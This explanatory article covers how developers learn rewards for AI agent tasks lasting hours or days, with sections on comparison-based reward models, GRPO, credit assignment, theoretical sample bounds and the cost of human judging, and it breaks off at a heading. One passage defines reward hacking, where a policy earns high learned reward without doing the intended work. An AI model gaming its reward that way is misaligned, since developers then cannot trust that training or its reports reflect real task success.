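# Learning rewards for AI agent tasks that last hours or days

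## Agent episodes, reward models and the credit assignment problem

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

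Some tasks are easy to score. If the task is to fix a bug in a program that has automatic tests, running them gives a score that is only as reliable as the tests. Researchers call any automatic check of success a verifier. Many tasks have no verifier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, which makes reinforcement learning harder to apply.

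Developers can try to learn the reward for agent tasks that last hours or days. They can collect pairwise comparisons, which are judgments that one of two attempts at the same task is better, and train a reward model to score new attempts as the judges would. They can also train a value critic, a model that predicts partway through an attempt how much reward is still to come. Researchers developed both methods before language-model agents existed, on much shorter stretches of behavior than agents now produce.

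A trajectory, or episode, is the full record of one attempt, including everything the agent wrote, did and observed. A step, or turn, is one action together with the environment's response to it. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The horizon is the length of an episode. This term causes the most confusion because people measure length in at least three ways.

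### Steps, running time and human time

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment research up to July 2026, describes how episodes have grown in both steps and tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The chatbots that developers trained on human preferences in 2022 and 2023 wrote single answers of about 500 tokens. Models that solve hard competition mathematics write 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more. Agent episodes run from 10 to over 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, about 260 times the length of an early chatbot's answer.

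Running time is different from the number of steps. An agent that starts a six-hour computation and waits for it has used six hours but only one step. Running time also adds up across agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, counted 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labor. Because researchers often run several agents at once, that figure doesn't show how long any single agent ran.

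The headline figures about "week-long tasks" usually come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and measure how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%, so it measures task difficulty. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon may never have run for 40 hours.

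In March 2025, METR's first paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the best models of the day at around 50 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to give reliable figures above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks and published an update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

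How far this carries over to ordinary work is disputed. In a November follow-up to its September report, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks needing four to eight hours, up from 13%. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark at the same reliability gives task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

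Both sets of numbers can be right. METR's core tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, while most real work lacks these properties. The gap matters for learned rewards because agents do worst on messy work, which is also where a verifier is hardest to build.

### Eleven days on one program

A case from 2026 gives a better feel for long agent work than any average. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and its creator wanted to move it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reckons that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year to rewrite its 535,496 lines. Agents running Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days, with Sumner supervising. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

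Sumner split the work into about 50 workflows rather than running it as one unbroken episode. Each workflow was a loop in which some agents wrote code and others reviewed it. One workflow produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, another translated all 1,448 files, and others repaired compiler errors and then failing tests. During the translation, 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the code. Two agents reviewed each piece of new code. They saw only the changes and were told to find out why the changes were wrong. Sumner read the outputs, and when something went wrong, he had Claude change the loop rather than fixing the code by hand.

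Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, written in a language that the port did not touch, which made it an unusually good verifier. But the tests could only be useful near the end, because none of the first full translation worked yet when the agents had finished writing and reviewing it. Anyone who wanted to know on the second day which agents were doing well would have had to judge the work some other way.

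### Turning comparisons into a reward

Asking people to rate attempts from one to ten requires them to share a scale, and they generally don't. Asking which of two attempts is better avoids the problem, but leaves the developer with a pile of choices where training needs numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every attempt has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the choice:

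P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%.

The reward model is a neural network, usually a language model itself, that reads an attempt and outputs r. To fit it, developers adjust the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. That means minimizing, on average over all the comparisons,

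loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the network currently scores A one point above B. If the judge preferred A, the loss is 0.31 and the network changes a little. If the judge preferred B, the loss is 1.31 and the network changes considerably more, lowering A's score and raising B's.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every attempt at a task changes nothing. A reward model trained only on comparisons can therefore rank two attempts, but its scores don't show whether both were terrible. Comparisons within tasks also don't put different tasks on one scale. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fits Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons between a software agent's attempts at the same bug, so it treats the scores as positions within that one task. The formula also assumes that quality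 lies on a single scale. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C even more often, which may not hold when one attempt is fast and another is careful.

Training agents this way goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), in which agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and took a few seconds to pick the better one. Each judgment therefore covered tens of steps at most. The reward network scored every step, and a clip's score was the sum of the scores of its steps. With enough overlapping clips, the network could learn which movements people liked.

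Most of what makes short clips easy to compare is lost when each clip is a day of work. Judging takes much longer than a few seconds, and the judge no longer sees everything. Wu and colleagues had to remove the agent's reasoning and shorten long outputs to fit two attempts into the AI judge's input. A single comparison still yields at most one bit (A or B), which now has to cover hundreds of decisions. Cutting the day into short clips doesn't restore the 2017 situation. A second of video is enough to see that a simulated robot is falling over, but ten minutes of debugging may look excellent and turn out, four hours later, to have been spent on the wrong component.

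### The same number for every step

Whatever the source of the reward, training has to turn it into changes to the policy. Policy gradient methods do so by way of the advantage, which is how much better an attempt did than some baseline. The update from one attempt is, in outline,

advantage × sum over all actions of (gradient of the log-probability of that action)

A positive advantage makes every action in the attempt more likely in the situation where the agent took it, and a negative advantage makes each one less likely.

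Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular way to get the baseline cheaply. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the group's own average serves as the standard. In the version that Wu and colleagues set out,

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Take four attempts at a bug, of which one passes the tests: the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (A related method, which compares each attempt with the average of the others and skips the division, gives +1 and −0.33.)

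If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. METR notes that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours of human time, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO would have learned only from the mixed third. The problem is worse on harder tasks. If an agent had a 13% chance of success on each task, OpenAI's March figure for four to eight hours of work, then 57% of groups of four would contain no success at all.

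A reward model can help here because it can rank four failed attempts. But dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between their scores. If the reward model scores the attempts 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as when one attempt passes and three fail. A slight and possibly mistaken preference therefore moves the policy as much as a passed test does.

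Suppose the successful attempt took 60 steps. The agent spent 15 of them reading the wrong module, deleted a configuration file, restored it, and then found and fixed the bug. All 60 steps, including the deletion, receive +1.73. In one of the failed attempts, the agent may have found the bug by step 5 and written the correct fix, then accidentally overwritten it near the end. The good steps in that attempt all receive −0.58. Zhang gives a similar example, in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. The credit assignment problem is working out which steps caused the result.

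A serious case of the credit assignment problem arose about two minutes into the Bun port's translation. One agent ran a command that set aside uncommitted changes in the shared copy of the code, another ran one that brought such changes back, and then a third command discarded uncommitted work altogether. Sumner noticed that the agents were damaging each other's files and had the instructions changed. A reward that arrived on day 11, when the tests passed, would have credited those commands along with everything else.

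A single final reward can still provide information about individual steps. Over many attempts, harmful actions appear more often in failures and helpful ones in successes, so errors in crediting individual steps tend to average out. This is why the method works as well as it does on mathematics problems. But when each attempt contains hundreds of decisions, the averaging requires many attempts, and each one takes hours to produce.

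### Rewards along the way, and forecasts of the end

An obvious remedy is to give feedback earlier. An outcome reward is a single reward for the whole episode, given at its end. A process reward is given for an individual step or stretch of the episode, such as one reward for reproducing the bug and another for finding the faulty function. Either kind can come from a program, a person, a reward model or an AI judge (a general language model prompted to assess the work, with no special training for it).

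A reward model scores what the agent has done, while a value critic forecasts how the episode will end. Some papers call both of them critics. Partway through an episode, a value critic might put the chance of eventual success at 0.40. The agent then finds the faulty function, and the forecast rises to 0.65. Next the agent deletes a file it needs, and the forecast drops to 0.30. Those changes, +0.25 and −0.35, can serve as the advantages of the two steps. If the only reward comes at the end, the changes over a whole episode add up to the final reward minus the opening forecast. The critic therefore divides one result among all the steps, and whether it does so correctly depends entirely on how accurate its forecasts are.

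The correct forecast also depends on which agent will finish the task. A half-repaired program might have a value of 0.3 if a weak agent will finish it and 0.9 if a strong one will. As training improves the policy, the critic's earlier forecasts become outdated, so it has to keep learning. A reward model that scores finished work has a more stable target, because a given program is equally good whichever agent wrote it. However, the policy may start producing kinds of attempts that the reward model never saw in training and scores inaccurately.

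Zhang defines the credit for a step exactly, as the difference in average reward between the action the agent took and an alternative. Measuring it requires restoring the situation just before the step and running the rest of the episode many times with each action, keeping everything else about the procedure the same. The result depends on the alternative and on the policy that continues the episode, so "the credit of step 12" has no meaning until someone specifies both. For a puzzle inside a simulator, the experiment is possible but takes a lot of compute. For an agent three hours into a job, with files changed, servers running and emails sent, restoring the situation may be impossible, in which case credit has to be estimated from a critic's forecast or a judge's opinion.

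### What would make a learned signal useful

Agreement with human judges is the easiest property of a reward model to measure, but it is not enough to evaluate the model. A model that picks the better attempt 90% of the time can still do damage in training, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Executable tests can be hacked too, so a learned reward should be compared with the imperfect tests people actually have.

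The decisive test of a learned signal is therefore a training experiment. Researchers train two copies of the same agent on the same tasks with the same budget, one with the signal and one without it, then compare them on new tasks using a measure that played no part in training. The budget has to cover judging as well as running the agents. A person who must read for two hours to choose the better of two episodes is an expensive source of one bit of information, and a value critic as large as the policy can add substantially to the cost of computing. The signal is useful if it produces a better agent and is affordable at the scale of real training.

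Few such experiments use episodes that last hours or days, because long episodes make every part of the experiment expensive. Wu and colleagues capped their training episodes on real software bugs at 40 steps. Their result is good evidence for episodes of that length, but whether it holds for a day of work depends on how the errors of judges and critics grow as episodes get longer.

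## What the mathematics says about judging whole episodes

Theorists have studied how many episodes a learner needs to find a good policy in a simpler version of this problem. In their models, the evaluator makes random errors of a known kind, and the rewards of individual steps usually add up to the reward of the episode. In some results, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the length of the episode, which would rule out whole-episode judgments for long tasks. In others, it grows only as the cube or fourth power of the length, which is still a lot of episodes but may be feasible. These results don't contradict each other because they start from different assumptions, but it is hard to work out which assumptions a software agent meets.

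### Noise that builds up step by step

The update from one attempt is its reward (or advantage) multiplied by a sum with one term for each action. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, start from this product to explain why training on long outputs often collapses. Write R for the final reward, T for the number of actions, and s_t for the gradient of the log-probability of action t. Without a baseline, one attempt gives the estimate

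g = R × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T)

Each s_t is random because the policy samples its actions. Given everything that happened before action t, its average is exactly zero. (The probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1, so a change that raises some of them lowers the others by the same amount.) Terms from different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the average squared length of the sum is the sum of the average squared lengths. If each step contributes v on average and the reward is either +1 or −1, then

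average of |g|² = T × v

The variance is this number minus the squared length of the true gradient. If the true gradient stays the same size, the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, like the squared distance covered by a random walk.

Suppose 100 attempts per update are enough for 60-step episodes. If nothing else changes, 600-step episodes need about 1,000 attempts per update for the same precision. Each attempt is also ten times as long, so the compute rises a hundredfold.

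But other things change too, so the horizon alone doesn't give a universal multiplier. For one thing, v varies greatly. Li and colleagues approximate it from the model's output probabilities, and on average their approximation equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. An even choice between two tokens contributes 0.5, while a 99-to-1 choice contributes about 0.02. A thousand tokens of near-certain boilerplate therefore add about as much noise as 40 even choices. An agent that spends most of its day writing predictable code may have an effective horizon much shorter than its token count.

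The true gradient can also grow. If every additional step has some influence on the result, the gradient can grow as fast as the typical size of the noise, which is proportional to the square root of T, in which case the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. In the bad case, one decision out of 600 determines the outcome and the other 599 add only noise.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward also helps, but it helps least at low success rates, where long tasks need it most. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and is unrelated to the size of the summed gradients, subtracting the average success rate p multiplies the average squared length of the gradient estimate by 1 − p. This is a 98% reduction when the success rate is 98%, but only a 2% reduction when it is 2%. Li and colleagues derive a better baseline, which changes from token to token and gives more weight to attempts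 that have accumulated more noise so far. In their reasoning experiments, it let groups of four attempts match groups of 32.

### How little a rare success can teach

A pass-or-fail label carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when passes and failures are equally likely. At success rate p, the average is

−p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p) bits

At a success rate of 2%, a success-or-failure label provides about 0.14 bits of information per attempt on average. Nearly all attempts end in an expected failure, which provides only 0.03 bits. A success provides 5.6 bits but occurs about once in 50 attempts.

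Even these small amounts overstate what the agent learns about its own steps. Suppose exactly one of 60 steps decides the outcome, and the outcomes are the only evidence of which one. Identifying it takes log2(60), or 5.9 bits. At 0.14 bits per attempt, that requires at least 42 attempts, even if the learner uses all the information.

GRPO does waste some attempts, because a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal. At a 2% success rate, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. On average, the developer has to run 6.7 groups, or about 54 attempts, to get one with both successes and failures. If each attempt takes six hours, that is about 320 agent-hours. Larger groups help slowly, because a group needs 35 attempts before it is more likely than not to contain a success.

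Pairwise comparisons are more informative than pass-or-fail labels only when the evaluator can see that one failed attempt got closer to success than another. If the evaluator knows only whether each attempt passed, two attempts at a task with a 2% success rate have different outcomes less than 4% of the time, and the evaluator must guess at random in the remaining comparisons.

### Judging an episode in pieces

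The developer could also ask for more than one label per episode. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) work out how much this helps in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. An episode has H steps, each with a hidden reward between −r_max and r_max, and the evaluator labels m segments of equal length. The paper considers two kinds of label. A binary label is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the probability of a thumbs-up is the sigmoid of the segment's total reward. A sum label is that total plus random noise from every step.

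They measure learning by regret, which is the reward that the learner loses, over all its episodes, by not having followed the best policy from the start. With binary labels, their upper bound on regret contains the factor

exp(H × r_max / 2m)

They also prove that every algorithm must incur a factor whose exponent is arbitrarily close to this one's. Take H = 24 and r_max = 1. The last two columns of the table give the chance of a thumbs-down for a segment in which every step earns 1, and for the same segment when one step earns 0.

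| Segments (m) | Steps in each | Factor in the regret bound | Thumbs-down, perfect segment | Thumbs-down, one bad step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | about 163,000 | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 6 | 4 | 7.4 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 24 | 1 | 1.6 | 27% | 50% |

The explosion comes from the sigmoid, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. The evaluator gives a thumbs-up almost every time whether the total is 24 or 23, so one bad step barely affects the labels. With one label per step, a bad step lowers the chance of a thumbs-up from 73% to 50%, and a few dozen labels are enough to show the difference. Because regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, multiplying regret by 163,000 multiplies the data needed for a given accuracy by about 26 billion.

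With sum labels, splitting the episode barely helps. If each step adds noise with a variance of 1, a single total for 24 steps has a noise variance of 24. Twenty-four separate step labels have a variance of 1 each, but the learner has to add them up to judge the episode, and their sum again has a variance of 24. Du and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret doesn't depend on m, the number of segments, apart from logarithmic factors. The weakness of a thumbs-up for a whole episode therefore comes from its being binary. A calibrated number for the same episode would not have this weakness, though people and AI judges rarely produce calibrated numbers.

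The exponent also depends on r_max, and therefore on the scale of the rewards relative to the evaluator's noise. Du and colleagues ran simulations with 100 steps and r_max = 0.5, and saw regret rise steeply as they reduced the number of segments from 20 to one. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 24 steps and r_max = 0.1. With those values, the factor falls only from 3.3 with one segment to 1.05 with 24. An evaluator who gives a thumbs-up to good episodes 80% of the time and to bad ones 30% of the time is far from the flat part of the curve, however long the episodes are.

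Liu and colleagues extend the theory of Du and colleagues from small tables of states to large problems in which known features describe each situation, and they let segments differ in length. Their regret bound grows with the square root of a sum to which each segment of length L contributes about exp(L × r_max). If r_max is 1, splitting 24 steps into six segments of four gives a square root of about 18, while splitting them into five segments of one step and one of 19 gives about 13,400, almost all of it from the long segment. Equal lengths are best under the standard analysis and also did best in the simulations, but Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better method could benefit from unequal ones. Agent work has natural break points, such as the moment when a module compiles, and an evaluator might judge more accurately there. The model doesn't capture that advantage because its evaluator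 judges every segment by the same formula.

### Do comparisons avoid the flat part of the curve?

These results all concern absolute labels. The Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons uses only the difference between two scores, so an attempt worth 24 beats one worth 23 as often as an attempt worth 1 beats one worth 0. Du and colleagues prove their lower bound using a problem in which every step earns either the maximum or slightly less, which pushes all the totals into the flat region. Comparing two such attempts would still be informative, so the exponential lower bound for binary labels doesn't carry over to comparisons as it stands.

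Comparisons also have a flat region. When two attempts have very different rewards, widening the gap barely changes the probability that the better one is preferred. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that a learner can turn comparisons into approximate rewards and then use standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Their method compares each new attempt with one fixed reference attempt, and asks for a comparison only when the reward functions that still fit the data disagree about the new attempt. The number of comparisons therefore depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how many episodes the agent runs. But it also scales with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope, over all possible reward gaps, of the sigmoid that converts a gap into a preference probability. For the Bradley-Terry formula with gaps of up to 24 points, 1/α² is about 7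 × 10²⁰.

That number covers the worst case, and attempts by the same agent at the same task usually lie closer together. If step rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical gap between two 24-step attempts is about 3.5 points, and the better one wins 97% of the time. At 2,400 steps the typical gap is about 35 points. Comparisons therefore still saturate, but more slowly than absolute labels, because the typical gap grows with the square root of the number of steps instead of the number itself.

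A judge who always picks the better of two attempts can still favor the policy with the lower average reward. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two policies. One earns a reward of 1 in 10% of attempts and nothing in the rest, while the other always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a perfect judge prefers it in only 10% of comparisons, because it earns nothing in the other 90%. If the judge instead follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the first policy wins 52% of the time. This judge makes more mistakes when the gap in reward is small, so the win rate reflects the size of the gaps as well as their direction. If the judge becomes a hundred times more sensitive to the same differences, the first policy's win rate falls to 34%.

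This example is realistic for long tasks, where an agent that sometimes solves the whole problem may lose most comparisons to one that reliably makes trivial progress. Xu and colleagues also prove that comparisons can be circular even without noise, with policy A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually beating A. Wang and colleagues propose a different target for such cases, the von Neumann winner, which is a policy (possibly a random mixture of policies) that wins at least half the time against every other policy. A von Neumann winner always exists, but it may not have the highest average reward.

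Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the better policy's winning margin is at least proportional to its advantage in average reward. They also assume a simulator that can start from any state. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. In each state it runs a tournament among the available actions, finishing every episode with the best policy found so far. The number of comparisons grows as H² × S × A / ε², for H steps, S states, A actions and a permitted error of ε. This was the first guarantee of its kind for a finite amount of data, and it contains no exponential term. The number of comparisons can still be impractically large. With 24 steps, 1,000 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.1, it is 576 million, before constants and logarithms.

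### When one label per episode is almost enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a more encouraging result for learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Each record contains all the steps but only one number, between 0 and 1, for the total reward. The method fits a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that the step rewards in each episode add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

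A function fitted to episode totals might overrate an early step and underrate a later one by the same amount, so that the totals still match. It would then give a badly wrong score to a new policy that keeps the early step and changes the later one. Jia and colleagues prove that this can't happen much in states that the recorded episodes visit often. Episodes reach such a state by many routes and leave it by many others. If the errors before the state differed between routes, they would combine with many different errors after it, and the totals would not match. Accurate totals therefore require the errors on each side of a well-visited state to be nearly constant across routes.

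The remaining danger is that the new policy goes where the records don't. Jia and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient C. For each state and action, they divide how often the new policy gets there by how often the recorded policy did, and C is the largest of these ratios. With n recorded episodes, the error in the estimated value of the new policy is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / n)

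The number of episodes needed thus grows with the cube of the horizon, so ten times as many steps require a thousand times as many episodes. That is a steep increase, but learning from step labels also brings this kind of increase.

Earlier theory used the same kind of ratio for whole episodes, where it can be far larger than for a single state and action. Suppose an episode has 24 steps with two possible actions at each, and the state records only the current step number. The recorded policy chose between the two actions with equal probability, and the new policy always takes the first. The ratio is then at most 2 for each state and action, but 2²⁴, or about 17 million, for the whole episode.

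Jia and colleagues extend the result to pairwise comparisons of whole episodes. The dependence on the horizon and on C stays the same, but the error gains a factor that includes exp(2 × V_max), where V_max is the largest possible total reward. This exponential is 7.4 when V_max = 1 and about 7 × 10²⁰ when V_max = 24, because the sigmoid is nearly flat for large differences in reward. The extra data needed to learn from comparisons therefore grows only polynomially with the horizon if the range of total rewards, in units of the judge's noise, stays fixed as episodes get longer.

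Developers who can restart an episode in the middle can estimate the advantage of each action under a fixed policy. In the same paper, Jia and colleagues also prove that using this advantage as the step reward preserves the best policy, whichever fixed policy the developer chooses, because the advantages along an episode add up to the gain over that fixed policy. Using the forecast of success as the step reward may not preserve the best policy, because the sum counts the same prospect again at every step. Suppose one three-step route has forecasts of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, and another has 0.8 at every step. The first route ends in certain success, but its forecasts add up to 1.2, while those of the second add up to 2.4.

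In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study learning from recorded episodes in which each of H steps earns between 0 and 1. With one total per episode, learning to within an error of ε takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, and they prove that no algorithm can do better. The corresponding lower bound for step rewards is H³/ε², so having only totals adds one factor of H. For 24 steps and an error of a tenth of the maximum total, the two expressions give 57,600 and 2,400 episodes. The hardest case in their proof is a chain with two actions per step and nothing to explore, so the extra factor comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number. Learning from comparisons between episodes has the same leading rate, multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison formula over the full range of totals.

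Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that gathers its own episodes as it learns. They replace coverage of a particular data set with coverability, which holds when a single mix of situations would cover all the policies under consideration. When it holds, one total reward per episode is enough, and the number of episodes needed grows as H³/ε², within about a factor of H of a leading method that uses step rewards. The same guarantee holds for comparisons between episodes. Their algorithm fits the reward and the value forecasts together. The common practice of fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can trap the agent in situations where it never collects the data that would correct the model, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough.

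### The assumption that language models strain

All the favorable results so far depend on different episodes passing through the same states. This happens in board games, where many sequences of moves lead to the same position. But a language model's state is its entire context, including every earlier action, so two episodes that differ at the first token never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage coefficient then becomes the coefficient for whole episodes.

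That coefficient may stay manageable if training changes the policy only slightly, but small changes compound. An update that makes each of 64 chosen actions 5% more likely makes the whole episode 23 times as likely. Over 640 actions, the same 5% makes it about 36 trillion times as likely. Collecting fresh episodes during training limits this problem because the data then follow the policy as it changes. It would also help if a short summary captured everything about the past that matters. For example, two agents that arrive at identical code by different routes are, for most purposes, in the same state, even though their contexts differ. No theorem here establishes how far real agent tasks can be summarized this way.

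Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyzes a case in which coverage does break down exponentially. Emadi assumes that each later stage preserves only a fraction η of the signal distinguishing a good earlier step from a bad one, so the evidence about a step shrinks exponentially with its distance from the end. For a semiconductor process with 10,000 test wafers and η = 0.85, final tests can reveal the quality of steps up to about 47 stages back. Doubling the number of wafers adds only about four stages. Running many continuations from the same point also helps little when their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of continuations provides no more information than ten independent ones. Emadi recommends intermediate checks, evenly spaced if all stages weaken the signal equally. Liu and colleagues also favor equal segments, but they do so to avoid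 long ones.

Emadi's result is partly reassuring. If good and bad early steps lead to almost the same chance of success, getting any one of them wrong hardly affects success. If an agent always recovers from an early detour, the learner gets little evidence about the detour, but the detour also does little harm unless time matters or many small losses add up.

Two other results show exponential growth in the number of episodes needed, without any such fading. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with only two steps, so length can't be the cause. A learner that sees a reward after each step needs about d²/ε² episodes, where d is the number of features, because it can use the mathematical form of each reward function to generalize to situations it hasn't tried. Adding the two rewards together destroys that form, so when the learner sees only the sum, the number of episodes grows exponentially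 in d. The guarantee based on coverability still holds because it doesn't use that form.

Ren and Xie assume good coverage but not that an episode's reward is the sum of its step rewards. In their example, an episode succeeds only if every step is right, like a combination lock with two choices per dial. Any learner working from recorded outcomes may need on the order of 2^H episodes, where H is the number of steps, even with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. For a lock with 24 dials, a million attempts labeled only by outcome can still leave the learner at least 22 percentage points short of the best success rate. With a label for each step, the learner would open the same lock after a handful of attempts.

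Agents start out better than someone turning the lock's dials at random. A 2% success rate over 64 steps corresponds to getting each step right about 94% of the time, so some attempts succeed and training can build on them. The lock shows what happens when the starting policy is too weak for the length of the task. It also differs from Emadi's fading signal, because an early error in a lock still makes the whole attempt fail. The label is uninformative because almost every attempt contains an error somewhere.

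### Rewards that don't add up, and judges who tire

Most real tasks fall between those where the value of each step simply adds up and those where every step must be correct. A program missing one feature is worth nearly as much as a complete one, but a program that deletes its users' files is worse than no program. Emadi considers a 100-step task with 99% reliability at each step. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only 37%. A reward model that adds up step scores would rate a flawless attempt only 1% higher than one with a fatal mistake. Ren and Xie identify conditions under which learning from other kinds of final result remains feasible. Roughly, different step rewards must lead to visibly different final results, and the difference must remain when the learner plans backward from the end. They also require a known rule for combining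 the steps, and nobody has written down such a rule for a week of software engineering.

These theorems also assume judges that are too reliable. Their noise is centered on the truth and follows the same formula for 24 steps as for 2,400. Suppose instead that judges become less precise as episodes get longer, so that the Bradley-Terry formula applies to the gap between two attempts divided by a number that grows with length. With a divisor of 1, a one-point gap gives the better attempt a 73% chance of winning, and it takes about 14 comparisons to distinguish that from a coin toss at the usual 95% confidence. With a divisor of 4, the chance drops to 56%, and the same confidence takes about 245 comparisons. If longer episodes also take longer to judge, total judging time grows by the product of the two increases.

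More comparisons can average out the noise from vague judgments, but they can't correct a judge's consistent preference for the tidier report or the more confident summary. Such a preference can affect the judgment more in a long episode, because the judge checks a smaller share of the work. Collecting more comparisons from that judge then reduces the learner's uncertainty without correcting the error in the reward it learns.

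## What it costs people to judge long agent work, and how far they agree

Researchers have timed people as they judge long work and checked how often they agree, though mostly on episodes much shorter than a day.

### More than an hour per comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, provides the measurement closest to day-long work. Professionals in 44 occupations, from law to nursing, turned their own real work into tasks that take an expert about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. The main comparison was between an AI model's deliverable and a human professional's.

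Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The first time an expert graded a given task, it took 109 minutes, while doing the task would have taken 404. At median wages, grading the task costs $86, about a quarter of the $361 it costs to do it.

These experts judged finished documents, spreadsheets and slides without seeing the trajectories that produced them. OpenAI has since built a successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives models' scores on it, but no figures for grading time or agreement between experts.

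Annotating the record of an agent's work can take a person longer than doing the task. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) cites an estimate of about two hours to annotate one agent trajectory on SWE-bench, where an experienced engineer would need about one hour to do the task. The study's own three annotators, all data scientists with over ten years' experience, needed only about 20 minutes for a customer-service trajectory and 30 minutes for a data-science one, but AI judges had already flagged suspicious steps, and the annotators only had to decide whether each flag and its explanation were right.

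In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), computer science students looked for the cause of failure in attempts that averaged 156 steps. Each attempt typically took them 30 to 40 minutes, or about 13 seconds per step, with AI-written summaries to guide them. At that pace, reading an attempt of 1,500 steps would take more than five hours, and comparing two would take more than a working day. In practice, people would probably skim and judge less accurately.

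### The bill for 10,000 comparisons

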